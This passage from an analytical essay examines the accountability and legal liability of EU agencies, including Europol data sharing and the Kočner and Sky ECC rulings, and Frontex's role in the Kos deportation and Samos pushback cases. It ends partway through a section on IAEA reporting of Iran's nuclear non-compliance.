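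Portugal and Europol are responsible for different steps. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) contains the main rules; it would replace Europol's current law but largely keep this part of it. Portugal still "owns" the phone data and can limit what Europol does with it, forbid Europol to pass it on, or set a date for deleting it. Portugal is responsible for the data's accuracy and for the decision to send it, while Europol is responsible for its own analysis and for sending the report to Spain.

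The sender also rates each item, with a letter for the reliability of the source and a number for the accuracy of the information. Europol can suggest a different rating but cannot change one without the sender's agreement. Minnesota's fusion centre would clearly have breached a rule like this when it dropped an FBI analyst's doubts from a report about a car bomb. The drawback is that Europol has to negotiate when a country rates its own information too highly. If Europol discovers that a country has supplied a false record, it must tell that country, which is then responsible for correcting the record.

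### Who watches Europol

Europol's Management Board has one representative from each member state and one from the Commission, the EU's executive. It sets the agency's priorities and adopts its budget, so it can change almost anything inside Europol. But the member states' own police forces supply the data and use the results, so the board has little reason to forbid a practice the police find useful. Under the proposal, the European Parliament would also choose a member.

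Oversight of Europol is almost as layered as Europol itself. The European Data Protection Supervisor, an independent authority that checks how EU bodies handle personal data, has the strongest powers of any outside overseer because it can order Europol to delete data. However, it does not supervise national police. National data protection authorities check whether a police force was allowed to send its data to Europol. If a case concerns data from a member state, the supervisor must ask that country's authority for an opinion and give it between one and three months to reply. If the supervisor disagrees with the opinion, it must give reasons and refer the matter to a board of European data protection authorities.

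The Joint Parliamentary Scrutiny Group brings together members of the European Parliament and national parliaments. It can summon Europol's executive director and the chair of the Management Board, and it hears from the supervisor at least once a year. Its recommendations are not binding, so in Mark Bovens's terms, it can question and judge Europol but cannot impose consequences. The European Parliament could impose some, because it approves Europol's funding jointly with the member states and signs off its accounts.

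### Why victims of a leak could rarely win

To win damages from an EU agency, a person must normally prove that the agency acted unlawfully, that they suffered damage, and that the unlawful act caused it (Riehle, 2024, *Court of Justice Establishes Joint and Several Liability*). The courts also require the breach to be sufficiently serious.

If a newspaper prints private messages from a phone that both Europol and a national police force have copied, the phone's owner can easily show damage, and the leak is unlawful whoever was behind it. But to win against Europol, the owner must show that the leak came from Europol. That is hard to prove, because the records of who opened the files are inside the two organisations and the newspaper will protect its source.

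Suing both doesn't solve this, because only the EU's own courts can order an EU agency to pay damages, while a claim against the police usually belongs in a national court. In each case, the defendant can blame the other, which is absent from that case. The owner of the messages could therefore lose both cases even though one of the two defendants must have leaked them.

The legal scholar de Coninck (2023), in *Europol's Joint and Several Liability Regime*, describes this as a problem of many hands and traces it to the design of the law. The EU's rules on damages were designed for cases where either an EU institution or a member state had done something wrong, not for agencies and national police working on the same files.

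### Kočner v Europol

In February 2018 a gunman killed the Slovak journalist Ján Kuciak and his fiancée, Martina Kušnírová. The Slovak police investigated Marián Kočner, a businessman, and asked Europol to extract the data from two phones they believed were his. Europol returned the phones with its reports and a hard disk containing the encrypted data. In May 2019 the Slovak press published material from the phones, including transcripts of intimate conversations between Kočner and his girlfriend.

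Kočner sued Europol for €100,000. He blamed it for the leak and for a report that linked his name to so-called mafia lists. In 2021 the General Court, which hears such claims first, dismissed the case. It found no evidence that the leak had come from Europol or that Europol had drawn up the lists.

His appeal depended on a difference between an article of Europol's founding regulation and its preamble. Article 50 entitles a victim of unlawful data processing to compensation from Europol or the member state. Only the preamble mentions joint liability, for cases where the victim cannot tell which of them caused the damage. A preamble is not binding, and the General Court had applied the ordinary rules. Advocate General Rantos, an adviser to the Court of Justice, argued that judges should interpret the article in light of the preamble. He noted that the Commission's first draft had included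 joint liability, partly to spare victims from having to work out who caused the damage, and that member states used similar rules in their national law.

The Court of Justice ruled for Kočner on 5 March 2024. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-755/21 P* (2024), a press release on the ruling, claims of this kind have two stages:

1. The victim sues either Europol in the EU courts or the member state in its own courts. He has to show that unlawful data processing took place while the two were cooperating, and that it harmed him. He does not have to show which of them did it.
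2. If Europol and the member state disagree about who should ultimately bear the cost, Europol's Management Board decides, by a two-thirds majority. The losing side can challenge the decision in court.

Someone had let unauthorised people see Kočner's intimate conversations, which was enough for the first stage. The Court awarded him €2,000 of the €100,000 he had sought.

The ruling settled who had to pay the victim without requiring anyone to find out who leaked the transcripts. The second stage could produce an answer, but only if Europol and Slovakia disagree over who should bear the cost, and €2,000 is hardly enough to argue over. The board's voting members also have an interest in the outcome, since any of their governments could be the next defendant. Before the judgment, De Coninck had hoped that joint liability would discourage agencies from using shared responsibility to avoid blame.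 Awards this small seem unlikely to do that unless there are many of them.

### Cases the ruling does not reach

The first real test of the new rule was a lawsuit over Sky ECC, an encrypted phone service popular with drug traffickers. French police intercepted messages from its servers in a joint investigation with Belgium and the Netherlands. Europol stored the raw data, cross-checked it and sent intelligence reports to the three countries. A Serbian man known as BW, whom the Dutch had jailed over cocaine imports, sued Europol and Eurojust, the EU agency that helps prosecutors work across borders.

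On 25 February 2026, the General Court rejected Europol's argument that it could not be liable for what member states had done, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly case law digest February 2026* (2026). Where joint liability applies, the General Court can examine how national authorities handled the data and hold Europol liable for their handling of it.

They then set two limits. First, the EU's treaties do not allow its courts to review national police operations, so Europol cannot be jointly liable for the way police collected the data. BW would have had to complain in France if French officers had intercepted his messages illegally, but he could have sued Europol if somebody had mishandled them afterwards. Second, joint liability exists only where EU legislators have expressly provided for it. They had done so for Europol but not for Eurojust, and the rule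 does not cover joint border operations either.

BW lost every claim for damages. His lawyer, Justus Reisinger, told Courthouse News Service (*EU coordination falls short of control*) that the case would continue on appeal. Europol's spokesperson welcomed the result as one of "a line of dismissals" and said the cases concerned legitimate support for national investigations.

Another dismissal followed within weeks in FF v Eurojust and Europol, where the claimant alleged that Europol had unlawfully processed data from national authorities. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Order of the Court (Eighth Chamber) of 12 March 2026* (2026) rejected the appeal as partly manifestly inadmissible and partly manifestly unfounded. One issue was whether the claimant had suffered any real damage.

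Kočner could show a judge a newspaper as evidence, but most people whose details are wrongly in a police database have nothing similar, and many will never learn that they are in it. Joint liability helps victims who know about the harm but not its source, while everyone else depends on the supervisor for protection.

### The deletion order of 2022

In January 2022 the supervisor announced that it had ordered Europol to delete a huge store of personal data. Europol's regulation allowed it to process data only about certain categories of people, such as suspects, their associates, witnesses and victims. But police forces had been sending it large datasets that also included people with no known link to any crime, and Europol had kept the data.

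Later that year, the EU's legislators passed a law that let Europol hold a dataset temporarily while it worked out which people in it belonged to a permitted category. The law also covered data that Europol already had. ITPro's *EU watchdog fights against rules permitting Europol's ‘unlawful’ data practices* reported that the supervisor wanted these rules scrapped. It asked the EU's courts to strike them down because, according to PYMNTS's *Europol faces new EU data probe*, they retroactively legalised past processing and undermined the supervisor's authority. The General Court dismissed the case as inadmissible in 2023, so it did not rule on that complaint.

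The supervisor ordered Europol to delete data, using a power that Washington's Tri-State committee never had. It still lost much of what it had won, because the governments whose police had sent the data also help write EU law. Legislators are entitled to change a rule they think is too strict, and police can rarely sort the contents of a seized server before looking at them. But changing the rule for data that an overseer has already ordered an agency to delete is harder to defend, because the agency learns that it may be able to wait out the next order.

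### The shared data space and its supervision

On 24 June 2026, the Commission proposed replacing Europol's whole regulation. The most ambitious part is a Police Shared Data Space, in which officers from several countries could analyse data together with Europol. National case files would connect to Europol's systems more automatically. Europol would also open support offices inside its national units, whose staff would report to both Europol and the national authorities. The Commission estimates the extra cost to the EU at about €1.05 billion, and expects member states to spend about €590 million over the first seven years.

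Parts of the proposal would give a legal basis to things Europol already does. EDRi's *Proposed Europol reform dangerously erodes privacy, automates surveillance, and sidelines oversight* (2026), an article the digital rights network published for the Protect Not Surveil coalition, says that Europol has been running several IT systems without specific regulation, and that the proposal would legalise them. The Commission presents the same chapter as a safeguard because it would define what each system is for and who may use it. Written rules are better than none, but if the coalition is right, this would be the second time in four years that the EU has dealt with an irregular practice at Europol by authorising it.

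The list of permitted categories would also constrain Europol much less. Europol would have to sort people into categories only "where applicable and as far as possible". Processing data about anyone else, an exception under the 2022 law, would become routine when necessary and proportionate for Europol's work. Europol would have to keep such data separate, delete it after use and inform its own data protection officer.

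Before starting a new and risky kind of data processing, Europol must consult the supervisor. Under the proposal, the supervisor would have eight weeks to give written advice, with no extension, and Europol could go ahead if the supervisor did not reply. In urgent cases, Europol could start as soon as it had notified the supervisor and send the remaining information up to four weeks later. It would then have to adjust the processing to fit the advice, but investigators might already have acted on the results by then.

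EDRi's article also claims that the reform shifts oversight from the supervisor to the data protection officer, a Europol employee with little independence. This is partly right, since the Management Board appoints the officer and writes the rules for dismissal. But the officer would have to tell the supervisor about any breach that neither the director nor the board fixed, and the supervisor would keep its own powers. The officer looks more like an extra internal check than a replacement for the supervisor, although the supervisor would probably hear about some problems later than it should.

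The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) on data protection, a companion text with the same title, would both strengthen and weaken oversight. It would ensure that the supervisor's power to impose fines covers the data EU agencies use in police work. But it would give agencies 96 hours instead of 72 to report a data breach, and require a report only if the breach was likely to pose a high risk to people. The supervisor might then never hear about smaller leaks, including a series from the same office.

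It may also become harder to tell who did what. Under the proposal, Europol is responsible for the data processing it carries out. But in the shared data space, a Spanish officer and a Europol analyst could work on the same files, and only good logs would show which work was whose. The supervisor had already noticed a trend towards more parties taking part in each processing operation, according to Statewatch's *No real safeguards for new Europol data powers, says data protection authority*, which covered an earlier proposal on migrant smuggling.

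### AI tools trained on police data

Europol also wants to build AI tools for national police forces, few of which could afford to develop them alone. The 2022 law already let it use personal data in research projects, and the proposal would add a secure environment for developing and testing AI systems.

Each project would need the executive director's approval. Staff would copy the data into an isolated system and could not use the results to make decisions about the people in the data. Europol would have to document how it trained and tested its algorithms. The country that supplied the data would have to consent and could withdraw its consent at any time. The article on research does not cover what happens to a model already trained on the data, which is the main practical difficulty with withdrawing consent.

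Europol would have to assess how a new type of project affected data protection, and inform the supervisor before the launch, only if Europol itself considered the risk significant. These safeguards also would not apply when it adjusted or deployed an existing tool, unless the change substantially altered the processing and increased the risk. A developer can improve an AI model in many small steps, none of which looks substantial. If a tool wrongly links somebody to a crime, a national police officer who trusted it will probably cause the harm, and Europol will have some reason to say that it only supplied the software.

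### Whether the safeguards are adequate

In EDRi's article, a coalition argues that oversight of Europol is weakening. It counts three reforms in six years, each giving the agency more power and money. More than 120 organisations urged the European Parliament to reject the previous one, on migrant smuggling, but it became law in 2025. The supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, has been more measured. Eunews' *Europol* (2026) reported in August that he had called for robust safeguards and real oversight to accompany the new powers.

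The Commission views Europol's record more favourably. Its review of the 2022 law found no evidence that the new powers had harmed fundamental rights, and it credited the safeguards. The finding is weak evidence because harm from a secret database is hard to see and the Commission was preparing to expand the agency.

Wannes Bellaert, a Ghent University researcher who studied how Europol exchanges data with private companies, offers independent support. He found that the 2022 law gave the agency considerable freedom, but that its oversight bodies and transparency rules were "generally sufficient" to counter this. His finding covers only one part of Europol's work, and he does not extend it to the reform. In *With greater power comes no extra accountability* (2026), he argues that the Commission wants to extend Europol's powers without fixing existing shortcomings in its accountability. The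 two positions are compatible, because oversight that was adequate for a smaller agency may not be enough for one that runs a common workspace for Europe's police.

### A missing liability rule

The proposal would also repeal the regulation under which Kočner won his case. Article 115 of the new text would make Europol pay for damage caused by its own departments and staff. The new text has no equivalent to the current Article 50 on victims of unlawful data processing, and it does not mention joint liability.

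The omission may be a side effect of the Commission's effort to align Europol's rules with the general data protection law for EU bodies. But it matters because the General Court said in the Sky ECC ruling that joint liability needs an express legal basis. If the text passed unchanged, Europol could argue that this basis no longer existed. The next person in Kočner's position might again have to prove who leaked the data, and many more officers could have had access to it.

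Legislators still have time to restore the joint liability rule. The Austrian Parliament's register of EU documents lists a working paper on the draft from 21 October 2026, so governments were still discussing it then. The change would take little more than a sentence, ideally in a binding article this time and not just in the preamble.

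## Frontex: who answers for a joint border operation

Marián Kočner won €2,000 from Europol under a rule that has no counterpart in the law on Frontex, the EU's border agency. That law requires Frontex to pay for damage its own staff cause and describes border management as a responsibility it shares with national border guards, but gives victims no method for separating Frontex's responsibility from theirs. Frontex has long argued that it only assists member states. On 18 December 2025, the EU's highest court rejected the broadest version of that defence in two cases, one about a deportation flight and the other about a raft, but it awarded no money in either.

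### Who does what

Suppose Greece asks Frontex to help fly a group of people to Türkiye. Greece is the host state, and it alone decides who gets asylum and who has to leave. Other member states lend escort officers, who take instructions from Greek officers and usually work in their presence. Frontex can charter the plane and pay for the operation. Its executive director and Greece draw up a plan that binds everyone involved, and a Frontex coordinating officer checks that they follow it, including the parts on fundamental rights.

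Liability mostly follows the chain of command. If a Dutch escort breaks a passenger's arm, Greece has to compensate the passenger under Greek law. It can ask the Netherlands for the money only if the escort was grossly negligent or did it on purpose. This rule is sensible for such injuries because the passenger knows whom to sue. It works less well when the flight should never have taken off, because Frontex planned and paid for the flight but gave the escorts no orders.

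Frontex does have one strong power. Its executive director must suspend, end or stop funding an operation if they consider that it involves rights violations that are serious or likely to persist. But the duty depends on the director's own assessment, and using the power would antagonise a government whose cooperation Frontex needs. The director did not use it in 2025, according to World Border Congress' *Frontex Consultative Forum publishes its 13th annual report*. This shows how little the safeguard restrains Frontex in an ordinary year, though it doesn't prove that an operation should have been stopped.

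Frontex's defence that it merely assists follows from this division of work. Greece decides, the escorts obey Greece, and Frontex helps. Each claim is roughly true, but together they let Frontex attribute every wrong decision to someone else. In *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Catharina Ziebritzki calls this "structural irresponsibility". Frontex's current law, from 2019, is meant to prevent it by making the agency fully accountable for its own decisions and for any activity for which it is "solely responsible", but Frontex is solely responsible for very little in a joint operation.

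### The flight from Kos

In October 2016, a Kurdish couple from Syria and their four children landed on the Greek island of Milos. Officials moved them to a reception centre, where they said they wanted to apply for asylum. Eleven days after their arrival, they were on a plane from Kos to Türkiye in a return operation that Frontex coordinated. They had thought they were going to Athens to apply, according to Eurojus' *The Luxembourg Showdown*. They later fled to Iraq, afraid that Türkiye would send them back to Syria.

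The Court of Justice of the European Union's *WS and Others v Frontex* (2025) recounts how the family complained in January 2017 to Frontex's fundamental rights officer, who has to act independently but works inside the agency. The complaint went to Frontex's executive director and to the Greek Ombudsman, who forwarded it to the Greek police. The police investigated themselves and refused to share their report, saying it was confidential. The officer closed the case in October 2020, almost four years after the flight. When the family objected that the final report did not discuss Frontex's role, the officer replied that Frontex had handled their complaints correctly.

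A forum existed and accepted the complaint, but it depended on the Greek police for the facts and could not make them answer.

The family sued Frontex in 2021 for about €96,000 in costs and €40,000 for their distress. To win damages against an EU agency, a claimant must prove breach, damage and causation, and judges may examine these in any order and stop at the first that fails. The General Court started with causation and dismissed the case in September 2023. It reasoned that only Greece could decide on asylum and returns, so nothing Frontex did could have caused the family's removal. It also held that Greece was in principle solely responsible for the flight, and that the family had chosen to go to Iraq.

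The General Court therefore never decided whether Frontex had broken any rules. Legal scholars, including Partipilo (2023), discussed the dismissal soon afterwards, and others criticised it.

Greece did pay. The family had also taken it to the European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, and in February 2023 that court approved a settlement. The family's lawyers later said Greece had agreed to pay each of the six €12,500 (€75,000 in total), plus €1,500 for costs. As in the imaginary case of Alder, Birch and Cedar, the member whose officers dealt with the victims paid, while another member of the operation had yet to explain its part.

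### A list of the wrong people

The Court of Justice set aside most of the dismissal. Its Grand Chamber, which hears the most important cases, ruled that Frontex must check that a written, enforceable return decision exists for every person a member state wants to put on a joint flight. A return decision officially declares someone's stay illegal and orders them to leave.

One of Frontex's two main objections was that only member states may judge whether someone should be returned. The Court agreed, but said that checking whether a return decision exists is different from reviewing it. Similarly, an airline checks that a passenger has a visa without assessing whether it should have been granted.

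Frontex also objected that EU bodies and member states owe each other good faith, so it must be able to trust the documents it gets from national authorities. It said it had no duty to look further unless something clearly suggested a mistake. This argument has some merit, because a joint operation would be unworkable if every member investigated every other member's paperwork. But Frontex confirmed at the hearing that what Greece had sent before the flight was a list of people who had not applied for asylum. A person can be on that list without having been ordered to leave. Frontex could therefore have trusted the list completely and still not have known whether it had any right to fly the family out.

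The new duty is a form of Colin Scott's redundancy that takes little extra work. It should catch missing return decisions but will not catch bad ones, because Frontex is still not allowed to examine whether Greece was right to order someone's return. A government that wants to remove people quickly could respond by issuing hasty decisions, which would pass the check.

The judges also held that Greece and Frontex can both be liable for what happens on board. Greece, as the host state, is liable for the escorts, but Frontex has its own duty to monitor the flight, and its staff may have contributed to a violation by neglecting that duty.

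On the family's flight to Iraq, the Court said that the General Court had treated frightened refugees like experienced businesses weighing up risks. If their decision to flee was a reasonable response to their situation, it need not break the causal link. This reasoning matters for other cases too, because people whom a state removes illegally seldom stay in the place they are sent to.

### The raft off Samos

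The family travelled on an official flight, but Alaa Hamoudi, another Syrian, says that Greek police put him out to sea, and no authority recorded his name. Such a pushback forces people back across a border without giving them a chance to ask for asylum.

*Hamoudi v Frontex* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) includes Hamoudi's account of what happened. He landed on the Greek island of Samos on the morning of 28 April 2020 in a group of 22. They climbed a hill and spent a few hours asking residents to call the police. The police came, took their phones and drove them back to the beach. Hamoudi ended up on an orange raft with no engine. The group had to change boats twice more and drifted until the next afternoon, when the Turkish coast guard picked them up. He says a surveillance plane operated by Frontex flew over them twice.

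Hamoudi later reached Germany, applied for asylum and sued Frontex for €500,000. As evidence, he gave the General Court his own statement, an article by the investigative group Bellingcat about a pushback from Samos on those dates, and four screenshots from its videos. He also asked the judges to order Frontex to hand over documents and to let him testify.

They did neither, and in December 2023 they dismissed the claim as manifestly unfounded. They noted that he thought the journey took place in April but could not remember the exact date. He had not named anyone else in the group, and he was hard to recognise in the pictures.

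It is difficult to see how he could have collected better evidence. Rafts have no passenger lists, the police had taken the phones on which people might have recorded the scene, and the 21 other witnesses were strangers whom Türkiye may have detained or deported. Frontex had two operations under way in the area and a legal duty to monitor respect for rights in them. It was the party most likely to have evidence, but it gained from keeping quiet.

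### How the burden of proof shifts

The Court of Justice held that the usual standard of proof would give Frontex immunity in practice. It replaced that standard, for pushback cases, with a sequence of steps:

1. The claimant presents prima facie evidence, meaning enough to make the claim credible at first sight, that a pushback took place in an operation in which Frontex participated and that he was there. A detailed, specific and consistent account can be enough.
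2. The General Court must then investigate, for instance by hearing the claimant and ordering Frontex to produce its records.
3. If nothing in the investigation rebuts the evidence, the court must treat the pushback and the claimant's presence as proved.

Hamoudi's statement met this test, and the Bellingcat article supported it. Frontex had answered that nobody had notified it of any incident. The Court would not accept this answer without further explanation, because Frontex had two operations in the area and a duty to know what was happening in them.

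There was also reason to think Frontex knew more. OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office, had investigated the agency, and parts of its report had leaked to the press. The report mentioned collective expulsions on 28 and 29 April 2020 and said two Frontex units had found published accounts credible, including Bellingcat's. According to Hamoudi, it also said that Frontex had moved its aircraft to avoid witnessing incidents, and that officers had kept silent for fear of retaliation by the host state. The General Court had not acted on his request for the full report, so this information came from a leak rather than official channels, as it had with American fusion centres.

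If the officers kept silent for that reason, the way joint operations work is partly to blame. A coordinating officer spends months at sea or in a small port, depending on the host state for access and often for company. Reporting the host's police puts that relationship at risk. A Frontex officer on a Greek island therefore has the inside knowledge that Dennis Thompson wanted overseers to have, but little of the independence he also wanted.

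The judgment applies the new presumption only to the pushback and the claimant's presence. Hamoudi still has to show that Frontex breached a duty and that the breach harmed him, though the documents he obtains during the case may help. Verfassungsblog's *Frontex Under Scrutiny* (2026) describes the rule more broadly, as also easing proof of Frontex's involvement and of causation.

Kočner could prove the leak but not its source, while Hamoudi knew whom he blamed but struggled to prove that anything had happened. Europol's liability rule would have done little for Hamoudi at that stage, and the presumption in his case would not have helped Kočner find the source of the leak. A victim of a shared operation can easily struggle to prove both what happened and who was responsible.

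### What the judges have still to decide

Both cases went back to the General Court, which must follow the Court of Justice on points of law. Neither claimant had won damages by late April 2026, when Carlier and Frasca described causation, damage and compensation as still open (*Time to ring the Bell*, 2026).

Causation may be the hardest question for the Syrian family. The Court of Justice said that a duty to check return decisions does not mean that every failure to check causes harm. Frontex could argue that Greece would have written the missing decisions if asked. The family could reply that Greece had no right to do so while they were waiting to apply for asylum. The General Court can also still begin with causation, so it could dismiss the claim again, on better grounds, without deciding whether Frontex did anything wrong.

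If the family wins, the judges will have to work out how much of the loss Greece's €75,000 has already covered. They have more to do in Hamoudi's case, because they decided it on damage alone the first time and have not yet examined Frontex's conduct.

The question of joint and several liability also remains open. The family asked the Court of Justice to hold Frontex liable for their whole loss, whatever Greece's share. The Court refused to consider this because they had not raised it in the General Court, where they had argued only that Frontex was liable in parallel for its own failures. Frontex also objected that joint liability would require an EU court to decide whether Greece was liable under Greek law.

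Carlier and Frasca think the argument could still succeed in another case. Advocate General Ćapeta, who advised the Court, had compared Frontex with Europol and suggested that Frontex can be liable for damage even where a member state is liable for the same damage. With Europol, it is hard to establish afterwards which party was at fault. In a joint return, Frontex and the state each have a full duty from the start to prevent the violation, which is arguably a better reason to let the victim claim full damages from either. But the General Court's Sky ECC ruling weighs against the argument, because no legislation expressly makes Frontex jointly liable.

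Without such a rule, the courts will probably assign separate shares, which could leave some victims worse off. Carlier and Frasca cite a warning about this from another commentator, Johan Callewaert. The Strasbourg court can rule against Greece but not against an EU agency, and until now a victim could ask it to hold Greece liable for an entire joint operation. Once a ruling officially assigns part of the blame to Frontex, the Strasbourg court may leave that part out, and the victim would have to bring a second case in Luxembourg to recover it.

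A pending case will test how far Frontex's duties extend beyond Europe. FM, a Sudanese asylum seeker stuck in Libya, says that Frontex sends the positions of migrant boats to Libyan authorities, who intercept the boats and return the passengers to detention and abuse. He wants the General Court to declare that Frontex should have suspended or ended this practice. In April 2025, the court postponed its decision on admissibility until it had considered the substance of the case. Frontex can more plausibly claim to be a mere helper here, because international rescue rules may require it to alert the responsible coordination centre about a boat in distress. The harm also happens later and is done by a government outside the EU, so causation is harder to show than it was for the flight from Kos.

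### Whether the public loses track of blame

Judges need proof of breach and causation, but voters and politicians can assign blame without it. If layering hides fault, it should confuse them too, but research on public blame suggests that it does so only in part.

Politicians use the layers of the EU system to shift blame. *Multilevel Blame Games* (2020), by Tim Heinkelmann-Wild and Bernhard Zangl, examines whom politicians blamed in public when EU migration policies ran into trouble. The 27 national governments and the EU institutions in Brussels can blame each other, but the paper links whom they blame to who made the policy and who carries it out.

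*Blaming Europe?* (2014), by Sara Hobolt and James Tilley, uses a 2009 survey of roughly 1,000 people in each of the EU's then 27 member states. Respondents said how responsible they thought the EU and their national government were for matters such as the economy, health care and immigration. Hobolt and Tilley compared these answers with those of experts and found that voters had a reasonable grasp of which level did more in which area. Voters' feelings about the EU also affected their answers, and opponents were readier to blame it when things went badly. This is bias more than confusion, so a simpler structure would not necessarily remove it.

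The clearest evidence that job titles help people assign blame comes from an American experiment. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, city, state and federal officials blamed one another. In *Attributing Blame* (2008), Neil Malhotra and Alexander Kuo asked people to rank seven of these officials by how much they deserved blame for the deaths and damage. People were randomly assigned to see the names alone or with each official's party, job title or both. Party labels led people to blame the opposing party's politicians, while job titles led them to more principled judgements about who had been in charge of what.

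The number of governments was the same for everyone in the experiment, so the difference came from the information. This contradicts the simple claim that layers hide fault, and it supports Thompson's advice to state clearly who has which task. The experiment is a limited guide to Frontex, though, because respondents got a short list of famous officials after a disaster that had dominated the news, whereas Hamoudi could not have named a single person who put him on the raft. It also measured whom people blamed, not whether they were right.

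Ziebritzki points out that independent reports had documented Frontex's involvement in violations for many years before these two cases became the first of their kind to reach the Court of Justice. Critics knew whom to accuse, but had no court that would act on the accusation. Hobolt and Tilley, whose book is subtitled *Responsibility without Accountability in the European Union*, found something similar among voters. People who hold the EU responsible for a failure have no EU government to vote out, so they tend to lose trust in the EU as a whole. A Greek voter angry about the raft off Samos can vote against the Greek government but not against the executive director of Frontex.

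## Nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates

The executive director of Frontex is supposed to notice violations and stop operations because of them. In arms control, governments have mostly kept those two jobs apart. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert uranium or plutonium from civilian use into bombs. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that its 193 member states have given up poison gas. Both send inspectors to establish facts and leave serious punishment to the UN Security Council.

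Governments are more willing to let in an inspector who cannot punish them, and more likely to believe one who has no quarrel with the country under inspection. But an inspector without the power to punish can report accurate findings for years without anyone acting on them.

### From an inspector's swab to the Security Council

Suppose an inspector wipes a warehouse wall and the swab picks up particles of processed uranium that the country never declared. Under the founding statute of the IAEA, she reports the breach to the director general, who passes it to the Board of Governors, a committee of 35 member states. If the Board finds non-compliance, it tells the country to put things right and reports the case to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. Somebody can block the process at every step:

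| Step | Who decides | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | The agency's inspectors | The inspected country, by refusing access |
| Report to the Board | The director general | The director general, by delaying or softening it |
| Finding of non-compliance, and report to the Security Council | The Board, by a simple majority of votes cast | Half of the governments that vote |
| Sanctions or force | The Security Council, with at least nine of 15 votes | China, France, Russia, Britain or the United States, alone |

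Findlay (2016), in *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*, shows that the reporting steps are not automatic, even though the statute uses the word "shall" for them. Member states have never agreed on what non-compliance means. The agreements that each country signs with the agency also allow more discretion than the statute does, and they require the Board to give an accused country every reasonable chance to reassure it. Findlay counted eight significant cases from 1991 onwards. The Board reported two of them, Romania and Libya, to the Security Council "for information purposes only", and the Council understood that no action was expected and took none.

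The Board has few penalties of its own. It can cut off technical assistance and ask for the return of nuclear material that the agency or its members have supplied. It can also recommend suspending a persistent offender, but suspension takes a two-thirds majority in the General Conference, where every member state has one vote.

### Inspected countries as governors

The General Conference also elects 22 of the Board's 35 members, to balance the regions. The outgoing Board chooses the other 13 for their advanced nuclear technology. The Board appoints the director general, with the Conference's approval, and controls his work, although neither he nor his staff may take instructions from any single government. Countries under inspection therefore help choose the inspectors' superiors, vote on the budget and can sit on the Board.

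Syria sat on the IAEA's Board of Governors in February 2006, when the Board voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. Syria voted against. At the time, it was secretly constructing a building in the desert that the agency later concluded was very likely a nuclear reactor. Israel bombed the building in 2007, and in 2011 the Board found Syria non-compliant with its safeguards agreement.

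It is hard to see who could judge violations other than governments that are themselves inspected, because almost every country with nuclear technology accepts some inspections, and the ones that accept the fewest already have the bomb. One hostile vote on the 35-member Board cannot block a decision. A hostile member's effect on the other governors probably matters more. Findlay describes a natural reluctance to report a fellow member, which leads the Board to ask for more inspections and another report instead. A government can lose more influence by falling behind on its dues than by breaking safeguards. One member could not take part in the Board's vote on Iran in September 2026 because it owed dues, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

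### Iran's first case, 2002 to 2015

In 2002 allegations emerged that Iran was building undeclared nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. Within about a year the inspectors had confirmed serious breaches, and diplomats in Vienna began to argue about whether the director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, should call them "non-compliance". The United States wanted him to use the term because the statute seemed to require that any such case go straight to the Security Council. Britain, France and Germany were trying to negotiate with Iran and wanted him to leave it out. The agency's lawyers told ElBaradei that he could choose. He used "breaches" in his November 2003 report, and the Board copied his wording.

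The Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency first found Iran in "non-compliance" in September 2005 and reported it to the UN Security Council five months later. The agency had set out the main facts more than two years before that report. The delay gave the Europeans time to negotiate, which was arguably sensible, but it was a political choice and had little to do with what the inspectors knew.

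Once the case reached the Security Council, the Council ordered Iran to stop certain nuclear work and, when Iran refused, imposed several rounds of sanctions, with Russia and China voting in favour. In 2015 Iran accepted tight limits on its programme and extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief.

The deal required the agency to finish its inquiry into Iran's past work on weapons. That December the director general, Yukiya Amano, reported no evidence of such work after 2009, but said that Iran had not cooperated fully and that some of its explanations were implausible. Two weeks later the Board closed its consideration of the matter. Its members wanted to protect the deal, which an open inquiry could have wrecked.

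### Uranium particles and the vote of June 2025

The United States left the deal in 2018. The same year, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, accused Iran of keeping nuclear equipment in a warehouse at Turquzabad, in Tehran. According to IAEA (2025), the agency's inspectors checked the claim by visiting Turquzabad in 2019. They visited two other undeclared places in 2020, and found man-made uranium particles at all three. Iran had already cleared a fourth site, Lavisan-Shian.

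Between June 2020 and November 2024 the Board passed five resolutions asking Iran to cooperate. Support was lukewarm. The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* (2024) reported 20 votes in favour and 12 abstentions on the June 2024 resolution.

In May 2025 a report by Amano's successor, Rafael Grossi, concluded that Iran had run a secret, structured nuclear programme until the early 2000s. It also concluded that Iran had kept leftover material or contaminated equipment at Turquzabad from 2009 until 2018, then moved it to places the agency could not identify. According to the Institute for Science and International Security (2025), this was the first time the agency had revealed that it thought the four sites and the missing material were connected. If Grossi was right, these items were in the warehouse when the Board closed its inquiry in 2015, though the agency did not know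 that then.

In a reply that the IAEA circulated, Iran suggested that saboteurs had contaminated the sites. It also correctly pointed out that the treaty does not forbid enriching uranium to 60 percent, as Iran was doing, and that inspectors were monitoring the stockpile. Nobody had found a bomb, and the case against Iran concerned undeclared material and missing explanations.

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran non-compliant by 19 votes to three, with 11 abstentions (UN Geneva, 2025). Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against and two members did not vote, according to DW. The margin was comfortable because abstentions don't count under the Board's rules, but 16 of the 35 governments did not support the finding.

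The IAEA's resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), also put off reporting Iran to the Security Council. The statute requires the Board to report non-compliance, but the governors decided only to "address the timing and content" of the report later, and they expressed support for the talks then under way between Iran and the United States. They did not send the report for another 15 months.

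The agency had therefore known about the particles for five years before the Board made its finding. Some of that time was unavoidable, because the finding rested on Iran's repeated failure to explain itself, which took time to establish. The 15 months after the vote are harder to defend as patience, because the Board had already judged the case.

### After the bombing

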